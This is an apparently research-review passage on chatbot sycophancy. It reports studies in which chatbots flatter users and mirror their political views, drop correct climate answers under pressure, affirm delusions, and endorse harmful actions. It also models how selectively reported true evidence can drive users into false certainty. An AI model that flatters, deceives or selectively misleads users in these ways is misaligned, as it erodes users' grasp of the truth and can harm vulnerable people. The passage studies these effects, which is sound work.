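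*AI Pandering* found that chatbots converged towards the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. A separate check by GPT-4o found that the simulated users mostly kept their initial views, so the convergence came largely from the chatbots.

The percentages probably overstate how readily a chatbot gives in to ordinary people. The researchers told the simulated users to persuade the chatbot and to end the conversation with a codeword once they thought they had succeeded, so one of the main measures of agreement depends on the simulated users' own judgment. Some of the claims were also easy to accept. For example, a chatbot can agree that people have a right to question official medical claims without conceding anything about vaccine safety. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as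 an upper bound because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

The factual questions that the researchers asked at the end of each session, in identical words for every user, are more revealing. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT said no outright in about 60 to 70% of sessions with the most conservative character, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. But it rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good in nearly every session, whoever the user was, and its answers about the main cause of global warming did not vary with the user's politics. ChatGPT's r was therefore well above zero on one question and close to zero on the other two. The researchers suggest that chatbots adapt their answers to the user when a question's wording leaves room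 to hedge, but keep to the consensus when hedging would look like misinformation.

Bisbee and colleagues also examined real conversations, and this part of their work comes closest to a direct estimate of r. They used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and a list of 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored the user's wording and ChatGPT's wording in each political conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms), leaving out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular slant. Across 7,674 observations, the relationship was approximately

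chatbot's score = −0.006 + 0.32 × user's score

This has the same form as m = c + r·b0, with c almost zero and the slope r about a third. When the researchers compared different conversations by the same user, the slope rose to 0.42. ChatGPT was apparently responding more to what the user wrote in each conversation than to any fixed impression of the user.

The 0.32 could be too low or too high as an estimate of r for opinions. The researchers consider it a lower bound because many users' wording was only a faint or misleading sign of their politics, and such noise lowers the estimated slope. It could be too high because a chatbot can repeat a word while rejecting the claim. For example, "There is no evidence that many illegal immigrants voted" would count as conservative wording. The logs also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

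### A pull towards the centre

By contrast, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times in March 2026, found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. This pushed most people slightly to one side but moved hardliners on that side back towards the centre.

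According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot in one experiment discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political views, several times each with simulated users. Half the users had a political character based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half had no political background. The experiment also matched users with chatbots based on polling about which ones Democrats and Republicans prefer.

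The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026), objecting that a conversation between two language models is not evidence of how a person would react. He also pointed out that the simulated users' final opinions came from a formula that weighted the initial opinion at 80% and the chatbot's reply at 20%. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% with a study of persuasion, but the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade people, and everyday chatbots are not. Rosen-Birch added that the analysis ignored sycophancy. This last criticism looks wrong, because Burn-Murdoch wrote that the result held after he had accounted for sycophancy, even when the chatbots knew the user's leanings.

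The objection to the formula is correct, but it does less damage than it seems to. The formula is the averaging model with w fixed at 0.2, so the amplification factor is

g = 0.8 + 0.2r

This is below 1 whenever r is, as it would be with any positive weight. The 20% therefore determines how much the chatbots moderate opinion in the analysis, but not whether they do. Burn-Murdoch measured the replies and found them milder, on average, than the hardliners' own views, but his data can't show whether real hardliners would give such replies any weight.

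### Why the findings are compatible

Bisbee and colleagues asked whether a chatbot leans towards whoever is talking to it, which is true if r is above zero. Burn-Murdoch asked whether its replies are less extreme than the user's own view, which for strongly opposed users is true if r is below 1. A chatbot with an r between zero and 1 therefore leans towards strongly opposed users while giving replies less extreme than their views.

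Take a chatbot with c = −0.5 and r = 0.5, and suppose that users move 20% of the way towards what they hear:

| | User strongly against (−4) | Neutral user (0) | User strongly in favour (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position the chatbot expresses | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Is it on the user's side of neutral? | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| User's view afterwards | −3.7 | −0.1 | +3.5 |

The transcripts alone would show the chatbot siding with both committed users, even though both held milder views afterward than before. The same numbers reproduce the pattern in the Financial Times. This chatbot repeats a view back unchanged only when that view is at c/(1 − r), or −1. Users to the right of −1 move left, and users to the left of it move right. A chatbot with c = +0.5 would lean the opposite way, as Grok did.

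The designs also differ in ways that would change r itself. A user who argues for a dozen rounds and stops once they win will get more agreement than one who discusses a survey question. Survey questions about policy also leave more room for an answer between the chatbot's default and the user's view than a claim the chatbot can only accept or reject.

An r above 1 would be much harder to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's result, because it would mean the chatbot went further than the user. Bisbee and colleagues come closest to finding this in how chatbots encouraged users to act on their views. Between 66% and 99% of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the character and the tone, contained some implicit or explicit encouragement to do so. For a user who came only to argue, that encouragement is stronger than what they said, although an opinion scale wouldn't register it.

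### Where the default lies

In other tests, too, many chatbots start somewhat to the left. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test that used a Danish questionnaire for matching voters with candidates. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties, and their positions were centrist or left of centre. In an American test reported by Business Today (2026), the model behind ChatGPT gave left-leaning arguments on nearly every political question and exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. Gemini gave both sides in about 93% of its answers.

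A chatbot that is balanced by default may not stay balanced when a user pushes. Vetto ran a benchmark in which a simulated user tried to draw models away from neutrality over 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged the results. On a single attempt, Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. The Gemini family therefore looks the least neutral in this test, though it looked the most neutral in the other. The tests differ in more than length and may have used different model versions, but one would expect this pattern from a chatbot with a c near zero and a fairly high r.

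The default can also depend on what the researcher measures. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended conservative outlets, especially Fox News, to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did, which fits the Financial Times result. But Grok was, if anything, less willing than ChatGPT to agree with conservative claims.

### Pressure and long conversations

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well chatbots handle climate science. It covered up to 33 models in 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). But when users repeatedly challenged the answers of 15 models, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (EconoTimes, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate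 Policies*, 2026).

The pressure was plain disagreement, a claim to be an expert, or an argument from made-up evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report doesn't give results for each of the 15 models, so readers can't tell how their own chatbot behaved. He tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and one of the three gave way. That is too few conversations to rank the products, but it suggests that an average over 15 models hides large differences.

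A University of Arizona study found that chatbots gave in much less often, even though its models were older. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood, such as that a square has five sides, in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (Kelley) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable.

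The results probably differ partly because the claims do. Invented evidence can't easily change an answer that is nearly certain, such as the number of sides of a square. The studies also counted different outcomes, since a model can abandon a correct answer about the climate without affirming a false one. In either case, a test that asks each question once would miss most of the effect.

As the previous section noted, r may start below 1 and rise as a conversation grows longer, but the evidence so far suggests that the direction of change depends on the model. On a scale where 1 means two texts are identical in meaning, Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbot's messages moved only 0.0016 closer to the user's per round. Most of this convergence occurred with the most conservative users, whose messages were least like the chatbot's at the start.

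A small experiment with delusional claims gives more reason for concern. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users, based on those in Hua's study, talk to a small Claude model, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models correctly criticised the claims when shown them on their own but affirmed them in conversation, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

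Luthra then tried to interrupt the pattern. The models openly disagreed with the user when told to be honest, when told that their replies had made the user more confident, and when asked to assess themselves. But they were affirming the claims again within a few turns, once the user returned to the original theme. Saying that the user was a senior expert or removing the emotional content made no clear difference. Most of the interventions involved only one model. Luthra's best guess is that the model's own earlier approval, which stays in its input, outweighs a brief correction. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could edit the earlier approving replies out of the conversation and see whether the criticism then lasts.

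404 Media describes a comparison of five models in conversation with a user who showed signs of delusion. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro performed worst. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed best, and the safer models grew more cautious as the conversation went on. A long record of a user's claims can evidently make a model either more cautious or more agreeable, and the effect seems to depend on the model's training.

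### What developers control

The over-agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that r depends partly on a company's choices. The replies changed within days, and users' opinions and writing styles can't all have changed that quickly. OpenAI hadn't meant to raise r that far, so a company's control over it is imperfect. The episode doesn't provide a figure for r.

Friendliness may raise r. Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute led a study of models made to act friendlier. In a comment quoted in Cynddl's post *Making AI chatbots friendly leads to mistakes and support of conspiracy theories* (2026), she said the change made them less able to push back when users had wrong ideas. A company trying only to make its chatbot more pleasant might therefore also make it more agreeable.

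Instructions can also change how closely a chatbot follows the user, at least for a while. A prompt put GPT-4o on the opposite side from each of Jiang and colleagues' participants, though it didn't stay there. Developers can also change when a chatbot adapts. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, suggested in Fortune (2025) that a chatbot could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it from there, instead of personalising it at once. Everyone would then hear something close to c first.

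Companies add their own instructions and features such as memory, so a model may behave differently in the finished product than in a laboratory. Researchers usually test models through the programming interface that developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared that interface with the ordinary chat window in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and notes that researchers almost never test the version people actually use. An r measured through the programming interface may therefore be wrong for the product.

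### The missing weight

Of these measurements of opinion, only Jiang and colleagues' debates recorded whether a human user's view changed. A simulated user is a language model generating likely text, so its statement that it has changed its mind doesn't show that a person's view changed. Burn-Murdoch had to assume a value for w, and Bisbee and colleagues studied only the replies.

The missing value, how far users move towards what they hear, makes a large difference. If r is 0.32, as in the WildChat conversations, and users move 20% of the way, one conversation shrinks the gap between opposed users by about 14%. If they move 2% of the way, the gap shrinks by about 1%, too little for most experiments to detect. The effect on users' certainty is even harder to determine, because different effects can leave the same transcript. A user at +4 who hears a reply at +2 might move slightly towards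 the centre, or might notice only that a knowledgeable source agreed with them and become surer of their view.

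## Mathematical models of users and agreeable chatbots

Bayesian models treat a belief as a probability, so they can represent the changes in certainty that the averaging model leaves out. New evidence changes the probability according to how much more likely that evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a user gives a business idea a 60% chance of working. The user thinks the chatbot agrees 80% of the time when an idea is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

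new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

so each agreement doubles the odds. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. Three agreements raise them to 3, then 6, then 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%.

If the chatbot in fact agrees with everything, it is equally likely to agree whether the idea is right or wrong. The ratio is then 1, and the correct estimate is still 60%. The user's arithmetic was correct, but one wrong assumption about the chatbot raised their confidence by 32 points.

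The calculation also treats each agreement as an independent judgement. If the second and third repeat the first, only the first should count, and the estimate should stop at 75%. This is a realistic worry because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input to its later ones.

The chatbot the user has in mind would agree 64% of the time, raising the user's estimate from 60% to 75%, and disagree 36% of the time, lowering it to 33%. On average, the estimate would stay at 60%. A chatbot that always agrees can only raise it.

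A user who suspects that the chatbot agrees with everything is misled much less. If the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of this, their confidence in their own belief peaks at about 68% after three agreements, which is still higher than the evidence warrants. It falls back to 62% after ten, because by then the user is about 94% sure that the chatbot agrees with everything.

### The delusional spiral as a loop

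Chandra and colleagues put this kind of reasoning into a conversation, where what the user says affects what the chatbot offers next. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who never miscalculates and has no confirmation bias. The question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model one of them is true, and the user starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

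1. The user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which the paper compares to the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. With probability 1 − π, the chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, giving whatever report would most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
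4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the report was impartial, and the next round begins.

If the user voices doubt one day and trust the next, the chatbot in this model supports each in turn, without aiming to convince the user of anything in particular.

A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds, even if that confidence later falls. Each report multiplies or divides the odds of the false answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the user reaches 99% once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12.

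Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare and came only from unlucky runs of evidence. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the simulated users spiralled. When π = 1, the chatbot's replies contain no information about the world, so whichever view a user happens to voice early on tends to grow stronger, and that view is false half the time.

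Invented evidence would mislead some people even without sycophancy. To separate the two effects, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that, with the same probability π, gave a random report regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. At π = 1 its reports amount to coin tosses, which would take just under a quarter of users past the threshold within 100 rounds. The sycophantic chatbot takes about half of users past it, and the difference comes from the feedback between the user's words and the chatbot's replies.

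### Misleading with true statements

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that could report only evidence it had drawn, but could choose which of the two pieces to mention. This helped, but spirals still became more common as π rose, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

An impartial report is misleading 40% of the time. A chatbot that selects evidence to support the false view can give a misleading report whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So once a user leans far enough towards the false view, most of what they hear supports it, even though every report is true. If the user voices the true view instead, only 16% of the reports are misleading (0.4²).

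With no limit on the number of rounds, the paper's settings give the following chances that an unsuspecting user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false answer. A 100-round limit would make some of these figures slightly lower.

| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
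| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Banning invention therefore prevents most of the spirals at high levels of π, but leaves the risk well above that of an impartial chatbot.

It isn't clear which row of the table describes real products. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70% as a rough estimate of π, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues. But in those tests, which used medical and mathematical questions, models dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. The 50 to 70% figure would also include cases where a model gave way to a user who was right. The percentages in the table also depend on the assumption that each round has two pieces of evidence, each 60% reliable, which Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. The percentages are useful for comparing chatbots, but not for forecasting effects on the public.

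### Examples that fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a slightly different mechanism. Its chatbot generates examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than picking the most flattering evidence. The user then mistakes these examples for a sample of real-world cases.

A user might give hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B 40%. Suppose a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. Seeing one raises the user's belief in A to 75%, and not seeing one lowers it to 33%. If the examples come from the real world, the user's belief in A moves towards the truth on average, rising to 67% after one observation when A is true and falling to 50% when B is true.

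Now let the chatbot generate the example from whichever hypothesis the user voices, and suppose the user voices A 60% of the time. The average belief afterwards is exactly 60%, whichever hypothesis is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. If p(h) is the user's belief in a hypothesis before the exchange, then averaging over the hypotheses the user might voice and the examples the chatbot might generate from them gives

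average belief in h afterwards = p(h)

The world appears nowhere in the calculation, so talking to the chatbot brings users as a group no nearer to the truth.

Individual users don't stay at 60%, however. Each example moves them toward A or B, which makes them more likely to voice that hypothesis next. After many rounds, about 60% of users would be almost certain of A and about 40% almost certain of B, whether or not A was true.

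The unchanged average depends on people voicing each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If a user instead always voices the hypothesis they favour, then with the same numbers their average belief in A rises from 60% to 67% after one example, even if B is true.

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 gives a true example of the rule, but the example also fits the guess, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would show this because it fits the rule but not the guess.

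The researchers recruited 557 people and assigned each to one of five versions of GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it. The first round always used the sequence 2, 4, 6, so the chatbot supplied only two more sequences.

| What the chatbot supplied | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
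| Sequences that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the unmodified chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot suppressed discovery about as much as the chatbot instructed to confirm each guess, and changed users' confidence by a similar amount. Batista and Griffiths call the two chatbots' effects statistically equivalent, but their test allowed the discovery rates to differ by almost 12 percentage points in either direction, which is a wide margin when the rates are 6% and 8%.

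A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise the user's thinking but none about which sequences to offer. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have been what held people back. The choice of examples mattered more. An unmodified chatbot might offer examples that fit a user's guess because it treats the guess as a request for help in checking it, one of several explanations Batista and Griffiths suggest.

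Contrary to one of the main predictions, sequences chosen to break the user's guess did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences chosen to fit it. The striking contrast is with the random sequences, a comparison the researchers describe as exploratory. People who saw random sequences also dropped out more often, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences. Losing some of the people who were stuck may have raised the random group's success rate, but not by nearly enough to produce a fivefold gap.

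The unmodified chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points on average. Most of the difference between groups arose because random sequences sharply reduced people's confidence in wrong guesses, while the chatbot's own examples did not. In this experiment, the chatbot mainly preserved certainty that people already had. Participants also had no strong feelings about even numbers, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for political beliefs.

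### Users who know the chatbot is agreeable

Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot replies this way (π). This user starts out considering every value of π equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the question at the same time. If the reports keep matching whatever the user last said, the user concludes that π is high and gives the reports less weight.

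Informed users spiralled much less often at every level of π. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot only for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Their rate declined from 0.6 upwards because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. These users learned little about vaccines, but their belief stayed near 50% and they did not become convinced of something false.

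When the chatbot could choose which real evidence to report but could not invent any, informed users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot at every level of π from 0.2 up. They also did worse with this truthful chatbot than with the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the evidence is real. If so, a developer who stops a chatbot from making false statements but not from selecting evidence could make its sycophancy harder for informed users to notice.

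Someone who knows the strategy can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a courtroom where 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor runs a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The test implicates 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it implicates. The judge knows how the test works and reasons correctly, but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

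There is still a limit to how badly an informed user can do. When reasoners with correct assumptions become 99% sure of something, they are wrong at most 1% of the time. So, averaged over all the levels of π that the user thought equally likely, only about 1% of informed users can ever become 99% sure of the false answer. At π = 0.5 alone, 31% of unsuspecting users do. Chandra and colleagues' model therefore implies that knowing about sycophancy removes nearly all of the danger, as long as the user knows as much as the informed user in the model. They rightly stress that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

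Real warnings give users far less information. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 SD and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11 SD. It didn't reliably change how right they thought they had been (0.08 SD lower, with a margin of error from 0.19 lower to 0.03 higher) or how willing they were to make amends.

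This doesn't quite test the informed user, because a label that lowers trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely to change people's conclusions by much more. The result does show that telling people about sycophancy in general gives them much less than a working model of the chatbot they are using. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept the warning as true of other users, or that feeling understood, which the label did not change, influences them in a way that reasoning about the source doesn't undo.

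### Two copies of a model talking to each other

The Bayesian models contain no language. For the simulations behind their account of belief amplification, Dohnány and colleagues instead had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot. Every conversation opened with the same worry that coworkers had left the user out of a team lunch, perhaps on purpose. The researchers varied the simulated users' initial paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions.

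The researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations, ten for each pairing of characters, and had another copy of GPT-4o-mini rate the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the user (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's somewhat more strongly (0.450). The analysis controlled for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's earlier paranoia.

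The figure for the chatbot's response to the user is evidence about chatbots, or at least about this small model when it plays an assigned character. The figure for the user's response to the chatbot is very weak evidence about people, because the copy playing the user probably goes along with what it reads too, and two agreeable programs will reinforce each other whether or not people behave that way. The simulated user also has no experiences outside the conversation. A real employee might go to work the next day and find that the lunch was for a project they weren't on, or might get bored and close the window.

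Using the same model as user, chatbot and judge is another problem, because all three may reflect the same assumptions about how a paranoid conversation should develop. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations provide little evidence about human thinking and present them as groundwork for controlled studies. A useful next step would be to repeat an existing human experiment with simulated users. If they didn't shift about as much as the human participants did, their shifts in other conversations would be weak evidence of how people respond to chatbots.

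These results also depend on which chatbot is tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes SpiralBench, an automated test in which one model plays a user for 20 turns. On this test, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. A loop that appears with one chatbot may therefore be weaker or absent with its successor, even with the same simulated user.

Real chat logs avoid the problem of the artificial user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-way model to the logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. The model predicted the users' messages better when it included the chatbot's influence on them. But one message can predict another without causing it, for instance when both are responses to something that happened that day.

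### What the results depend on

Unsuspecting users in Chandra and colleagues' model go wrong because they treat the chatbot's reports as impartial through 100 rounds, however closely those reports follow their own words. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) proposes a model in which users expect some sycophancy and discount it, so only the unexpected part can mislead them. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually discount. In two widely reported cases of delusion, chat transcripts show that the users came to suspect sycophancy but kept spiralling, so suspicion alone may not be enough to protect people.

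Users in these models also have no source of evidence besides the chatbot. In Chandra and colleagues' model, when a fully sycophantic chatbot reports only true evidence, 64% of the reports it gives someone nearly certain of the false answer are misleading. On average, each reply moves that person 0.28 of a step in the wrong direction. An independent report with the usual 60% reliability moves them back by 0.2, so two such reports per reply would be enough to move the average user toward the right answer. If the chatbot invents its evidence, it would take more than five. Some people in these cases withdraw from friends and family, and so lose the protection of independent evidence.

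Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion using a model that borrows its mathematics from physics. In the model, a user's belief tends to drift back towards uncertainty, and feedback works against this drift. The strength of the feedback, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. In the paper's example of a user with no initial lean, the belief returns to 50% if a is below 1. If a is above 1, the belief settles at one of two extremes, with about 84% confidence for a = 1.5 and about 90% for a = 2.

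Strong enough evidence can still dislodge the false belief. The amount needed is nearly three times as great at a = 2 as at a = 1.5, so a modest increase in feedback makes recovery much harder. If the chatbot selects its evidence to suit the user, the evidence becomes part of the feedback and no longer helps. Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit any of these values to real people, so the model shows that a threshold could exist, but not where it is or whether anyone is near it.

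The results depend on the user's starting belief. Chandra and colleagues' user begins at 50%, but few people give even odds to the idea that they live in a false universe, one of the delusions behind the paper. The researchers found that starting users closer to the truth lowered all the spiral rates without changing the overall pattern. But the pattern reverses when users start close enough to the truth. If a user starts about 99% sure of the true answer and there is no limit on rounds, the chance of a spiral is about 90 in a million with an impartial chatbot and only about 2 in a million with one that invents evidence at π = 0.5. The risk is lower with the sycophantic chatbot because the user almost always voices the truth and the chatbot confirms it.

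That protection disappears if people talk mostly about what preoccupies them. Suppose the same user keeps raising the strange idea because it is interesting, while still thinking it almost certainly false. At π = 0.5, 70% of the reports would then support the strange idea, and an unsuspecting user would almost always spiral within 100 rounds. The prediction therefore depends on how closely the ideas people bring to a chatbot match what they believe, which neither paper measured. Chat logs could show which ideas a person raised and how often, but not how likely the person thought them at the time.

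Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist an agreeable chatbot's influence. They argue that if perfect reasoning isn't enough, ordinary reasoning won't be either. But people who change their minds slowly depart from ideal reasoning in a way that protects them here. A user who gave each report half the weight that Bayes' rule requires would need 23 more misleading reports than accurate ones to reach 99% confidence in a false belief, instead of 12. Real people might be more vulnerable than the ideal user because of confirmation bias, or less vulnerable because they don't take a chatbot's remarks very seriously.

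Both models treat sycophancy as a fixed property of the chatbot, but companies can adjust it in response to how people use the product. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who can't judge its reliability in their own field. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating, which moves answers away from what the user believes. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, even though agreement itself earns the company nothing. Most people probably do check what surprises them. In this analysis, that habit protects each user from errors but also gives companies a reason to tell users what they already think.

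## Experiments with chatbots told to agree or disagree

The Bayesian models show what agreement could do to a user's beliefs, but not how people react to it. Researchers can find out by instructing one chatbot to agree with its users and another to disagree, then randomly assigning people to one of the two.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told one group's chatbot to validate the person's view and another's to question it. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o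 with no added instructions. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people.

The agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it also lowered certainty. If these are points on a 100-point scale of support, two people who would have been at 20 and 80 after the control group's chat about pets would end up about 65 points apart with the agreeable chatbot and about 55 apart with the disagreeable one. The amplification factor g would then be about 1.09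 for the agreeable chatbot and 0.92 for the disagreeable one. These changes are small, but each came from a single short conversation.

People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and consistently chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers' instructions had slanted both. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

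People considered the disagreeable chatbot highly biased, yet it moved them almost as far as the agreeable one, which they considered fair. The averaging model can explain this, because it multiplies the weight a user gives the chatbot by the distance between their positions, and the disagreeable chatbot is much further away. A user at +3 might hear +4 from the agreeable chatbot and −3 from the disagreeable one, which are distances of 1 and 6. If both moved the user equally far, the user gave the disagreeable chatbot a sixth of the weight they gave the agreeable one.

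The unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the paper as finding that standard models have no effect on political attitudes, which slightly overstates the result. Even the chatbot told to agree moved people by less than three points, and an effect half that size might well go undetected in groups of about 270. Still, the unprompted GPT-4o evidently had less effect on gun control views than the chatbot told to agree. The difference can be smaller on other tasks. In the number puzzle described earlier, Batista and Griffiths found that an unmodified GPT-5.1 hindered people about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

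In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested whether agreeable chatbots affect users through the facts they supply or through validation. Some of the chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the user or only disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one. The researchers found no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. People's enjoyment, however, depended mainly on validation.

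Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on opinions. This fits Chandra and colleagues' model, in which a chatbot misleads users by choosing which true evidence to report. The evidence for this conclusion isn't conclusive, because a significant difference between one pair of groups and no significant difference between another doesn't show that the two differences are themselves different. If the conclusion is right, a company could have an agreeable chatbot stay warm but mention the inconvenient facts, and so keep most of what people enjoy about it while removing most of its effect on their opinions.

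### Personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied advice about users' own behaviour. They first tested 11 existing models on 11,587 queries, without telling the models to agree or disagree. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where strangers judge people's behaviour, all chosen because the forum had condemned the writer. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

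These rates count only the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the median model, that was 885 of a possible 3,027 replies on everyday advice questions and 1,432 of 6,560 on harmful actions. So on both kinds of question, the models usually didn't give a clear verdict, but when they did, they often sided with the user.

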